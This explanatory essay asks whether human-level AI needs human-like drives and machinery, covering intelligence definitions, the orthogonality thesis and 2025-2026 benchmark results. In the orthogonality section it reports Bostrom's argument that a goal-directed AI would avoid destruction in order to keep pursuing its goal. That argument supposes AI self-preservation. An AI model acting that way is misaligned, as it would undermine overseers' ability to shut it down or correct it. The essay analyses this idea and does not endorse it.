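# Whether human-level AI requires reverse-engineering human nature

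## Human-level, human-like and general intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, driving cars or holding a conversation. Since its early days, the field has pursued two ambitions that its researchers often mention together: a machine that performs as well as a person, and a machine that thinks and acts like one. Besides having skills, people get hungry and frightened, feel shame and favour their own group. Does a machine need anything like these traits to match human abilities or to behave well? If so, its builders face a large task of reverse-engineering, which here means working back from measurements of people's brains and behaviour to the principles by which they operate.

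Much of the confusion comes from treating three different targets as one. *Functional general intelligence* is the ability to do a wide range of cognitive tasks well, whatever the internal workings. Writers usually call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and use the term loosely enough that some think AI already has it. Readers of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* debated that claim. *Human-level* performance matches that of people on some task or range of tasks. A *human-like* system resembles people in its behaviour, errors, internal processes or motives, whether or not it performs as well as they do.

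### Level and likeness

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level from human-like AI by what is measured. A human-level machine is at least as accurate as people. A human-like machine gives the same spread of answers as a population of people, is unsure about the same cases and makes the same sorts of mistakes. It may still score lower than people, and a machine that outscores them may use methods no person uses.

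"Human-level" also needs a comparison group, because people's abilities differ greatly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the term expresses a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes fixing this by placing a system within the whole distribution of human performance, separately for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. The scale runs from a level where nearly everyone succeeds to one that only a tiny fraction of people reach.

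Whether an AI system is human-like depends on the level at which it is compared with people. David Marr, who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that one can understand any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Marr used bird flight as an illustration. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses the same example to distinguish two kinds of explanation, the abstract principles of flight and the mechanisms that make it possible. An aeroplane obeys the same aerodynamics as a bird, although it has no feathers.

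A machine can be human-like at one of Marr's levels and not at the others. Ying and colleagues point out that it might reach human-like judgements through non-human internal representations. Their definition of "human-like" covers only behaviour, which they place closest to the computational level. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaviour is not enough, because a system could produce human-like outputs without really thinking.

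Not everyone accepts Marr's scheme. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes proposals to split the algorithmic level in two, and adds that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation. Motives also have no obvious place in the scheme. They probably fit best at the computational level, because what an agent wants determines which problem it is trying to solve. If so, a machine could reason in the same steps as a human while pursuing goals that no human has.

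### Whether humans are general intelligences

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) opens with a hypothetical company that has announced a working AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers explain that their AI is *human-level* and that most people cannot do either task.

Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. A single task that some agent can learn and no human can is then enough to show that humans are not general. There are many candidates, such as estimating a face from a recording of a voice, or inferring age and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina, both of which software can do. People also do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route through a set of points. Yampolskiy borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann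 LeCun, in which an infant's optic nerve is cut and its million or so fibres are reconnected in a fixed random order. The signal still carries the same information, but LeCun is confident that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well, because its wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene. A learning program that did not rely on this would do equally well with either arrangement.

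A faithful copy of human abilities would therefore not be general, since it would inherit the gaps in them, and a general machine would not be human-like, since it would do things no human can. In Yampolskiy's scheme, AGI includes every human skill by definition, so its abilities differ from ours only by including more. Functional general intelligence is a looser notion, under which a system can do a great many things well and surpass humans at some tasks, yet still fall below ordinary people at others.

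Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected the premise when LeCun restated it in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also noted that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

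This is largely a disagreement about which idealisation should be called "general". Yampolskiy's standard may be too high for any finite system to meet, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves dismiss such definitions as unfeasible. Neither side disputes the point that matters for building machines, which is that evolution shaped the particular set of things people do well and a machine can be good at a different set.

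### Two ways to multiply

Suppose that two systems multiply ten-digit numbers. System A is always right. System B is slow, and goes wrong in the ways people do.

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit products and a long addition. If a careful adult with pencil and paper got one product in 200 wrong and did everything else perfectly, the final answer would be right about 61% of the time (0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times). Hardly anyone would manage it without paper. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, lists ten-digit multiplication among the tasks to which the human intellect is not adapted, because it needs so much working memory.

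Human errors follow recognisable patterns. Kraut and Pixner (2022) explain in *Language does arithmetic* that most wrong answers to simple multiplication problems come from the times table of one of the numbers being multiplied. For 3 × 6, people are more likely to accept 12 than 13. They are also more likely to accept 12 than 24, because 12 shares its tens digit with the correct answer, 18. The usual explanation is that memory stores these facts in a network, so a problem also activates the neighbours of the right answer. The tens digit has less influence on German speakers, who say the units before the tens, than on English speakers. Since errors vary with language, System B would have to resemble a particular kind of person, such as a German speaker, rather than people in general.

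| | Level | Likeness in behaviour | Likeness in process |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Above human | None: no errors, no slowness | None, if it uses ordinary computer arithmetic |
| System B | Human, if its speed and accuracy match the comparison group; otherwise below | High | Impossible to tell from the answers alone |

Marr's levels matter for the last cell. System B might retrieve its products from an associative memory like the human one, or it might be an ordinary calculator with a delay and a routine that substitutes wrong digits at the rates psychologists have published. Its answers would look the same either way. Neither system is generally intelligent, since both can only multiply.

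Real machines have made errors of a different kind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are unreliable at long calculations unless they can use a tool. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56% right. When its tens digit was wrong, it still matched the correct digit in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Models of similar size from two other families, Llama and Gemma, did not show this pattern, though they were also much less accurate.

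In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had leading models of 2025 add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Some of the mistakes were ones schoolchildren make, such as missing a carry when a column came to exactly ten. In others, the model had in effect misaligned the two numbers before adding them. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits strings of digits into groups of three before the model processes them. AI systems had by then won medals at international mathematics competitions, so few people would expect such broadly capable models to have trouble with addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, avoided most of these errors when it could run code.

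### Where likeness is the standard

Nobody would choose System B over System A, except perhaps to study people. Ying and colleagues agree that copying human errors may be counterproductive where a task has a correct answer. But judgements about what is morally permissible, socially appropriate or funny have no agreed correct answers, so for these they want to compare machines with the full distribution of human answers.

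Existing tests are poor measures of whether a machine answers as people do. Ying and colleagues put questions from nine of them to 117 people, whose answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 72% on moral permissibility but 45% on whether a remark was supportive, slightly worse than a coin toss. The figures for individual tests are rough because only 30 questions were sampled from each, but a machine with full marks on the supportiveness test would plainly not be answering as most people do.

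*Moral psychology* is the empirical study of how people make moral judgements and act on them. It is descriptive, so finding that most people excuse a certain kind of lie does not settle whether that kind of lie is excusable.

### Human nature, drives and values

Philosophers disagree about what "human nature" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Nature* records doubts about whether it refers to anything. Species change and their members vary, so it is hard to find a trait that all humans have and no other animal does. Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts this and defines human nature more modestly as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. This includes fear at an unexpected noise, although some people with brain injuries lack it and many animals share it, but excludes the belief that water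 is wet, because people learn it from contact with water.

The part of human nature relevant to AI is psychological: drives such as hunger, emotions such as fear and shame, biases such as the one against outsiders, and social instincts such as kindness to friends. Machery stresses that there is nothing wrong with lacking a trait that belongs to human nature. Some of these traits, such as the bias against outsiders, are not good to have.

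Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts to a score, offers terms for describing how such traits might arise in a learner. The *reward function* is the rule that scores what happens to the learner and so shapes the goals it develops. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, gives the example of a program trained to play Reversi. If it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it becomes very good at winning. If the signs are swapped, it becomes very good at losing, which is in effect a different game.

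On Byrnes's account, the brain also has a reward function, which mainly involves the hypothalamus and brainstem. An *innate drive* is an unlearned part of that function, set by the genes, for instance that eating when hungry is good. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that evolution built in more immediate rewards, such as food and warmth, because a reward for survival or reproduction would come far too late for the animal to learn from. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because some define the term more broadly than others.

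*Learned values* are the goals and preferences an agent has after training or upbringing. Hunger and a newborn's liking for sweetness are innate, but a fondness for bean stew is learned. Jakobsen, Byrne and Andersen (2026), in *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, had 70 Danish adults eat twelve portions of fava beans, a food they did not know, over three weeks. Those who ate the beans plain came to like them more. Those who ate them with barbecue spice, or with oil for extra calories, showed no significant change in liking. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The evidence that a food's calories increase liking for it is good in animals but much less clear in humans. Even with food, it is hard to predict the learned preference from the innate drive. Designers of learning machines have a similar difficulty,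 because they write the reward function but the values come out of training.

There are three ways to make a machine human-like in more than its ability to calculate. Reverse-engineering means finding the principles behind human drives and judgements and writing them into the design. Imitation means training the machine on records of what people say and do until its output resembles theirs, without anyone having to state the principles. Emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer.

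Whether any of these routes is worth taking depends on what the human features are for. Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety, 3. Two subsystems*, separates innate drives that are plausibly essential for general intelligence, such as curiosity, from other human drives, such as a drive to be kind to one's friends. If that is right, a machine might need a few human drives to think well and still lack the ones that make people considerate. Finding out whether a mind needs human nature to learn and solve problems would not settle whether it needs human nature to have good values, which depends on where concern for others comes from.

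## The case that general intelligence does not need human nature

Many AI researchers judge intelligence by what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. On this view, fear, shame and loyalty are traits of one kind of intelligent animal, and a machine needs them only if they help it perform some task.

### A measure with nothing human in it

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the best-known mathematical statement of the view in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found a common core, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

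In their framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins were biased, an agent that tracked the results could detect this and change its guess.

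The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum (Σ) runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in the light of everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the light of the same history.
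- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.
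- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

Suppose a very simple environment takes 5 bits to describe and a board game takes 20, so their weights are 1/32 and about one in a million. A program that plays the board game perfectly and earns nothing anywhere else scores about 0.000001. A crude learner that picks up a tenth of the available reward in the simple environment scores about 0.003 from that alone, over 3,000 times as much. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a basic program that keeps statistics on which actions have earned reward.

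Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for a body, emotion, language or resemblance to people. In the Turing test, by contrast, a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. Legg and Hutter repeat the common complaint that this is a test of humanness. To pass, a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors. At least one human has failed such a test, because a judge thought no person could know so much about Shakespeare. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score especially well on their own measure, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Yampolskiy's argument that humans are not general intelligences supports this doubt.

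The measure has practical defects. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so a usable test has to approximate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explores this approach. The complexity also depends on the reference computer, so choosing a different one can change which of two agents ranks higher. And any environment with people in it probably takes a long program to describe, so it would count for very little in the score, and an agent might score well despite being bad at dealing with people.

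Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also doesn't settle what an agent needs to score well on it. They treat emotions and consciousness as relevant only so far as they affect performance, and they allow that emotions might. If something like fear were the only workable way to learn to avoid disasters, every high-scoring agent would need it. The definition therefore shows that human nature is not part of general intelligence itself, but leaves open whether an agent needs some of it to perform well.

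### Intelligence and final goals

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sets the agent's goal through rewards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which goals an intelligent agent could have of its own. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defended the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent, however clever or dull, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where a mind's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other.

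By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which makes the thesis easier to defend. In his view, a very intelligent being need not discover what is right and be moved to do it. David Hume's claim that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would support this, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might plan superbly without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. Parfit calls that irrational, but the man could still plan flawlessly.

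Bostrom allows some exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very dull system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also warns in a footnote that the thesis is only about what is possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligence.

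Bostrom says that it would be easier to create an AI whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi, than one with human-like values and dispositions. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they had nearly identical brains and would be close neighbours in the space of possible minds. An alien might share some human motives, such as protecting its offspring, because it too had evolved, but an artificial mind need not share any.

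Bostrom gives this comparison in a single sentence without arguing for it, though the reasoning is easy to supply. A programmer can specify the digits of pi in a few lines, but nobody can specify kindness that way. Building an agent that has a simple goal is harder than specifying the goal, however, because training on a simple reward function may not produce a simple goal. Today's leading systems also don't directly test his comparison, because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing before being trained to do tasks.

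Some humanlike behaviour does not require human nature. Bostrom points out that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay in existence, so that it can keep working towards the goal. It would therefore avoid destruction even if it did not fear death. Similarly, people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to file them.

### Likeness as a further step

These ideas support the argument that making a machine human-like is a further step beyond making it capable, and a harder one. Its four premises vary widely in quality.

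A machine can match people at a task by getting the answers right, and there are usually many ways to do that, while being human-like in process or motive means working in roughly one way. Few capable designs should therefore be human-like. This logic is hard to dispute, and capable AI has so far had an unhuman profile. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. But engineers do not pick designs at random, and training on human writing steers them towards human-like output. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, researchers reported in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. AI became human-like in conversation well before it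 could prove the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so the claim that few capable designs are human-like holds for process and motive but not for conversation.

Reinforcement learning needs something to score, and many tasks provide it because their answers can be checked, whereas human-likeness has no agreed test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a similar view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI and expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Researchers can compare a machine's answers with the spread of human answers,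 as Ying and colleagues propose, but nobody has a test for whether a machine feels shame. Much ordinary work, such as managing a team, has no checkable answer either, so the lack of a test may hold back general capability as well as human-likeness.

The claim that buyers pay for capability and not for human flaws is the weakest of the four. Nobody wants a calculator that makes human mistakes, but people do want some human-like things from a machine, including sympathy. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, describes a lonely user who feels consoled by a chatbot, and thinks the user is responding to a projection. If that is right, companies can sell the appearance of warmth and have no commercial reason to build whatever lies behind it in people.

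The premise that the innate circuits are largely unknown is well supported at present, since nobody can write down the human brain's reward function. This lack of knowledge is an obstacle to reverse-engineering but not to imitation or emulation, although some cognitive scientists have offered a proof that learning a human-like mind from human data is computationally intractable.

Together, the premises make it likely that a machine can become highly capable without acquiring human motives. They give much weaker support to the claim that machines must become capable before they resemble humans in any way.

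### What machines could do by late 2026

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues made a much stronger claim in *Nature*. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argued that large language models already have general intelligence. The four academics, who come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, define it as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, with humans as the model case. Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen, Belkin and colleagues credited the leading models with the lower two.

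Much of their case consists of separating what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have because of evolution. In the passages that Daily Nous and its readers quote, they dismiss several supposed requirements:

- Reliability: people also have false memories and state them with confidence.
- A body: we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence.
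- Independent goals: the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly whenever someone asks, would be intelligent without ever starting anything.
- Fast learning: a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who needed a single year.

Daniel Story, one of the commenters, noticed that Chen and colleagues start from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then call it bias when critics count tasks that involve movement. These two positions are inconsistent. Another commenter, Will Conner, objected that Hawking was an embodied person with aims of his own, which makes him a poor stand-in for a disembodied system. Conner also thought it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, which an oracle does not do. The chess example compares two players who have finished learning,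 so it works only if intelligence is what a system can do now. If intelligence is the ability to learn, as several psychologists in Legg and Hutter's collection thought, the one-year player is more intelligent.

AI models have become much more capable since February. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

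METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimate of their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error of plausible size would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. He cites OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI, in which models manage much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests.

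How long a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but it climbed steadily beyond that. One would expect this unevenness from systems that reach a human level without being very human-like.

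The most striking result came from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* describes the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems solved with AI since September. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent experts confirmed it the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, believes no human yet fully understands the proof.

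A proof of this kind is correct whatever produced it, so human understanding is evidently not needed for a result of the highest difficulty. But in the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge recalls steering the work towards a promising analogy before Claude outpaced him. The result therefore does not show that a machine working alone would choose good problems or sense which approach was worth trying. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis could still struggle with a task like planning a wedding.

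### Whether performance amounts to thought

Some critics argue that no level of performance would be enough to show that a machine is intelligent. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin returned to the example of an enormous look-up table that stores a reply to every possible input. It could pass any test conducted through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin argues that it is not mere bias to treat people differently, because when we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we already know that the person has a normal human brain and produces the behaviour in much the way we would. Similarly, shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but they would need to look harder if they knew someone had been making convincing imitations.

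Legg and Hutter had already accepted the consequence of this objection in 2007. If a look-up table really could succeed across a huge range of environments, they would call it intelligent, however it worked. Many people will find that hard to accept, but it is consistent, and it shows that Legg and Hutter use the word "intelligent" for a different purpose than Maudlin does.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the comparison between people and language models is lopsided because we do not fully know what produces human thought, but we do know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for understanding. Before crediting a machine with general intelligence, he would want to see behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain. This standard is too strict, because people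 would fail it if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing what a system was trained to do is also different from knowing how it does it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Salvaggio argues that engineers train language models to produce the signs by which people recognise a mind, so it is circular to treat those signs as proof of one. This is a good reason to distrust the Turing test, but a much weaker reason to distrust a proof that a computer can check, because a merely plausible proof would fail the check. Salvaggio concedes this for programming, where code either runs or does not.

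The criticism is most useful when it yields a prediction. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus stress in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that different processes can lead to the same behaviour. They cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. If this is typical, a machine that matches people on familiar cases may behave differently on unfamiliar ones, which would matter a great deal in practice. Their other claims have held up less well. They wrote that models struggled with long tasks and that AI's mathematical results mostly recombined existing techniques on problems that were sometimes just obscure, a description that does not fit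 the Riemann hypothesis.

Salvaggio and Vannacci hold that language models do what they do without human-like thought. If they are right, nothing the models can do requires such thought. These critics are therefore closer than they appear to the functional view on whether capability needs human nature. The remaining disagreement is about how far such performance can extend and whether it should be called "intelligence".

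### Whether ethics is the easy part

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts that an AI could be dangerous but rejects the idea that giving it good values is the hard part. In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he calls understanding present-day human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need that understanding to follow a story, and even more to manipulate people as Bostrom fears, since someone who seems completely amoral is bad at winning others over. Davis also finds it hard to see why getting a machine to follow human morality would be technically difficult once the machine understands it.

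Davis proposes naming admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI cannot influence them, and telling it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI would know their views from biographies. Davis offers this only as a minimum standard, enough to stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving us. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, argues that he overstates his opponent's position, because Bostrom never describes general intelligence as easy to build. Giving an AI ethics could be easier than making it superintelligent and still be very hard.

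Davis looks right that a machine can understand human morals. Language models that can pass for people in conversation must have learned a good deal about what people resent and admire. The step from understanding morals to following them is much weaker, as his own example of a master manipulator shows. Such a person understands other people's morals and uses the knowledge against them. The orthogonality thesis implies that more intelligence would not by itself lead an agent to follow morals it understands. An instruction helps only if the machine already has the goal of obeying it as intended, and training has to produce that goal somehow.

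The panel of the dead has problems too. Its members never considered many things an advanced AI might do, such as running thousands of copies of a mind, so the AI would have to guess their verdict, and people would have trouble checking the guess. The verdict also depends heavily on who is on the panel. Davis says he would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that worked out its own. Yet in 1700 many respected Europeans saw nothing wrong with the slave trade, and a panel of them might not have ruled out enslavement, one of the two outcomes he most wants to prevent. A better panel would avoid this, but whoever chose it would be relying on their own moral judgement.

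Even so, the proposal has an advantage over copying human nature, because the machine would have to model human disapproval accurately but would not have to feel it. Davis admits that the scheme is impossible until an AI has a very powerful understanding of the world. By his account, then, adding the ethics would be a small step, but only after most of the intelligence was in place.

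## The case that human-level intelligence needs human-like machinery

Many cognitive scientists and neuroscientists think that machines will need more of the human mind than the functional view allows. Children learn to talk, handle objects and guess what other people want from fairly little experience, and these researchers doubt that a machine could do as well without some of the same equipment. They disagree about what that equipment is. The candidates are basic knowledge that infants already have, a body that has to stay alive, a life among people who teach and cooperate, and the specialised signals the brain uses to train itself. Each implies that a machine without it will fail at something, so each can be checked against the AI of 2025 and 2026.

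### What infants already know

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes "start-up software", abilities that appear early in childhood and speed up later learning. One is intuitive physics. By two months, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. Another is intuitive psychology, the expectation that other agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. A child watching someone play a new video game can assume that the figure on the screen is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, and can quickly work out which objects are good and which are dangerous.

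Lake and colleagues compared people with DQN, a DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score alone. DQN reached human level on 29 of them but did badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and then must reach it before time runs out. The table also includes BBF, a later program that was limited to about two hours of play per game (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023, *Bigger, Better, Faster*).

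| Player | Practice at Frostbite | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional games tester | 2 hours | 100% |
| DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| DQN with smarter replay of past experience | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| The same | 116 hours | 19% |
| The same | 231 hours | 46% |
| The same | 924 hours | 83% |
| BBF | 2 hours | 55% |
| Two of Lake's co-authors | 15 to 20 minutes, after a two-minute video | 155% and 180% |

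Random button-pressing gets about 1.5%. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the researchers did not all start the test games the same way and the co-authors' figures come from single games.

Lake and colleagues cared about flexibility as much as speed. Someone who can play Frostbite can also try for the lowest possible score, or beat a friend narrowly to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would need retraining for each new goal, and changing the objects' colour would ruin its play. Lake and colleagues predict that a machine without causal models of objects and agents will need far more experience than a person to learn an unfamiliar task, and will fail when the goal changes.

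Lake and colleagues do not insist that these models be innate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis go further in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*. They think humans are probably born with an understanding that the world consists of lasting objects, a sense of geometry and quantity, and the basis of an intuitive psychology. They argue that AI should start with a similar core because learning everything from scratch is needlessly hard.

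Soon after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Marcus and Davis argued that deep learning would struggle with exact inference and with keeping track of particular individuals, because it stores facts as approximate patterns of numbers. They noted that BERT, a related model, could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and added another. The claim about inference has held up poorly, since Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, that proof relied on Lean, which works with exact symbols, and Marcus and Davis had recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

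### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The prediction about slow learning held up longer. BBF weakened it in 2023 by slightly exceeding the human level on a combined measure of 26 Atari games. It had no built-in intuitive physics. It used a larger network, replayed its experience many times, and learned partly by predicting its own later internal states. But BBF beat the human score on only 12 of the 26 games, and in Private Eye it scored about 40 points against a human score of 69,571.

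Language models also did poorly at first. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared 517 people with five leading models on learning how new environments work, and the people did better in every environment and on every type of task.

The ARC Prize Foundation's test *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) comes close to testing Lake and colleagues' argument directly. It consists of new games on a coloured grid, without instructions or a stated goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that a player needs only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents. The score depends on how many actions a machine takes compared with a good first-time human player, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The ratio is squared, so a machine that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for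 that level. In March 2026 people could solve every game, and every leading model scored below 1%.

Six months later this gap had largely closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that an earlier model did far better if it kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. Some of the original failure was therefore a memory problem. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best score on the more restrictive setup was 81.2% by early December.

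Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Lake and colleagues considered this kind of model-building the hallmark of human learning, and they may have been right that a fast learner needs such models. Marcus and Davis advised building in core knowledge, but that turned out to be unnecessary for these games.

There is some doubt about how unfamiliar the games were. Claude Opus 5 had raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which its gains were much smaller. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. That pattern would fit training on similar puzzles,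 though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used, and the finding may not apply to Astra, which is a different model.

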